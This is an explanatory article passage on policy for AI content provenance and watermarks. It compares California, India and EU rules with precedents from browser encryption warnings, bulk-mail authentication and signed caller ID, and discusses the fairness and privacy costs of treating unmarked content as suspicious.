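From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, will apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They will have to check for provenance data in a widely adopted format, tell users when it is available, and let users inspect it. They also may not knowingly strip it from uploads. This ban addresses the loss of provenance data on platforms, which wider adoption by AI companies can't fix. The Act doesn't require platforms to treat content without provenance data as suspicious.

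Friedl notes on Verfassungsblog that India puts most of the responsibility on intermediaries, the companies that host or carry other people's content. Under rules in force since February 2026, the largest social media companies must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic content clearly. An honest user with an unmarked photograph only has to answer no, but that answer would be false for an unmarked AI video.

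Friedl thinks the EU has done less than China to involve platforms. Article 50(2) of the AI Act binds AI providers, and the Act's code of practice only encourages them to work with the sites that distribute content.

None of these laws penalises people merely for posting unmarked items, which is sensible while so much genuine material is unmarked. However, other systems have moved from rewarding a mark to penalising its absence, and their experience shows when that might become reasonable.

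### Websites without encryption

In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser began showing "Not secure" beside the address of every website that didn't encrypt its connection. An encrypted site has a certificate, issued by an organisation that browsers trust, showing that the server controls that web address. Like digital signatures on photographs, these certificates depend on each producer adopting the system.

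That February, Google had reported that over 68% of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android was encrypted, as was over 78% on Macs and Chromebooks. Of the 100 largest sites, 81 used encryption by default. Traffic shares give large sites more weight, so coverage among small ones was probably lower.

Roughly a quarter to a third of page loads were still unencrypted when Chrome warned about them, which was very low coverage for a warning by the standards of banknotes. But the warning was true of every unencrypted page, because someone on the same network could read or alter what the site sent, however honest its owner was. The warning described the connection, so Chrome didn't have to infer anything about the owner from the missing certificate.

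Google also introduced the warning gradually. In January 2017 it applied only to unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. By then the nonprofit Let's Encrypt was issuing free certificates, so price was rarely an obstacle for site owners. A site that received the warning still worked, with the words "Not secure" beside its address.

Dishonest people can get certificates too, because a certificate shows who controls an address, not whether they are honest. Google removed Chrome's padlock icon in 2023 because many people had taken it as a sign that a site was trustworthy. By then, the pressure to encrypt had made the padlock so common that it no longer set sites apart.

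### Unauthenticated bulk mail

Email providers went further and refused messages. In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Gmail applied its strictest rules to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. They had to publish a list of the servers allowed to send their mail, digitally sign each message, and tie these checks to the sender address the recipient sees. Gmail at first delayed some of the mail that broke the rules and later began rejecting a share of it.

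Email authentication was already common a decade before Google imposed its 2024 rules. In 2013, Google reported that 91% of the non-spam mail reaching Gmail came from authenticated senders, although only about three-quarters of incoming mail used both of the main methods.

The mail service could also identify for itself which senders the rule covered, because a company that sends thousands of messages a day can't easily hide its volume. Such a company can be expected to have someone who can set up authentication. People who send only personal email face a lighter requirement, which their email provider normally meets for them. A social media site can't sort photographs in the same way, because a fake and a genuine eyewitness picture can both arrive as one upload from an unknown account.

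### Signed caller identity

In June 2021, American regulators began requiring large phone companies to sign the caller's number on calls over internet-based networks, in an effort to stop callers from displaying false numbers. The signature has three levels. At the highest, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At the lowest, it vouches only for where the call entered its network.

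Coverage was incomplete when the duty began. Many smaller companies had until 2023 to comply, and older parts of the phone network couldn't carry the signature at all. A call could start with a valid signature and arrive without one, much as a photograph loses its manifest on a social media site. A phone company that blocked every unsigned call would have cut off many honest callers.

The regulator instead penalised phone companies. From September 2021, they had to refuse calls received directly from any other phone company that had not registered in a federal database and described how it was preventing illegal robocalls. They could still accept unsigned calls from registered companies.

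Fraudsters also obtained signatures. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic politician who was not involved. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had signed them at the highest level and later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. The signature helped to identify the company responsible, but it had also made a false number look verified when the calls went out.

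### When a missing mark can fairly count against someone

| System | Coverage when the penalty began | Who bore the penalty | What happened to the unmarked item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted websites, 2018 | 68–78% of Chrome traffic | Site owners | It still opened, with a warning |
| Authenticated bulk mail, 2024 | 91% of legitimate mail to Gmail had some authentication by 2013 | High-volume senders | Gmail could delay or refuse it |
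| Signed caller identity, 2021 | Incomplete, with many small companies exempt until 2023 | Phone companies | It usually still connected |

The harshest penalty came where marks were most widely used and honest senders could easily comply. It was also reasonable because senders could see the rejection and fix the problem. The telephone system had the least reliable marks, so its regulator was right not to penalize unsigned callers.

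Signed photographs are much more like the telephone case. Most cameras don't sign, platforms remove signatures, and a photographer can't repair a picture that someone else has reposted. The browser warning is a better model for informing viewers, provided the wording describes only what is missing. "This picture has no record of its origin" would be true of every unsigned picture. "This picture may be AI-generated" would also be true, but Adena and colleagues' results suggest that an honest outlet could lose readers because of it.

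Suspicion of unmarked content is easier to justify when its producer has promised to mark everything, as a newsroom might for its own website. Suspecting every file without a manifest is harder to justify because, as Susser and colleagues note, it assumes a fairly stable and centralised environment in which the sites that carry content preserve the records. Social media is not yet such an environment.

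### Old photographs, cheap phones and anonymous witnesses

Penalising unmarked items would hurt honest people who can't add a mark. Someone who photographed a police raid in 1998 didn't have a camera that could sign the picture. An archive could scan and sign the print, but its signature would show only that the archive vouched for the scan and when it was made. Exempting pictures taken before a certain date would help, but a deceiver could then claim that a new fake was old.

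Owners of cheap or older phones face a similar problem, and it would outlast the first wave of adoption. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 eyewitness pictures, 50 of them fake, and no fake has a signature. If phones sign 10% of the genuine pictures, a newsroom that rejects unsigned pictures would discard 855 genuine ones to stop 50 fakes. If phones sign 90%, it would still discard 95, almost two for every fake. Those 95 would come disproportionately from people with less money, and perhaps from countries where new phones are expensive.

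The newsroom could instead use the signature to decide which pictures to check first. It might publish a signed picture after a quick look, but call the owner of an unsigned one and compare the picture with other footage of the scene. The owner of the cheap phone would still face a delay, which matters if the news is urgent. Once the newsroom has checked a picture, it can sign the published copy itself, so that later viewers rely on the newsroom's reputation rather than on the phone.

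The mark that would make anonymous witnesses credible might also identify them. The risk depends on how the producer manages its signing keys. Google says its Pixel 10 phones use each key for only one picture, so that nobody can use the keys to link two pictures to the same phone.

AI watermarks can raise the same problem for a witness who uses a chatbot to translate or tidy a statement. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, gave each of 16 simulated customers a separate watermark key. Someone with all the keys could tell which customer had produced an item at least 96% of the time. An outsider with no keys who had studied up to 4,000 texts from each customer identified the right customer for 73% of new texts marked with one common method, compared with about 6% by guessing.

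When all the customers shared one key, the outsider did little better than guessing. Companies can therefore protect anonymous users by not giving each account its own key, but they then lose a way to trace abuse. The experiment used open models and doesn't show that any AI company identifies its customers in this way. Still, the risk of being identified gives a careful witness a good reason to avoid marking tools, so a missing mark can result from caution as well as deceit.

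Treating a missing mark as proof of honesty can also be unfair to students. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on students who used AI only for permitted help with grammar. The AI changed more words in essays by non-native English speakers than in those by native speakers, so their essays carried stronger watermarks and were more likely to exceed the detection threshold. A university that took a watermark as evidence of cheating and its absence as evidence of honesty could accuse a student who had followed the rules, while clearing one who had AI write the whole essay and then changed a quarter of the words.

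Researchers have proposed setting separate detection thresholds for different groups of writers. The university would then need to know each student's linguistic background, which a student could misreport. A simpler safeguard is to consider other evidence in both cases, such as drafts or a conversation about the essay, before deciding who wrote it.
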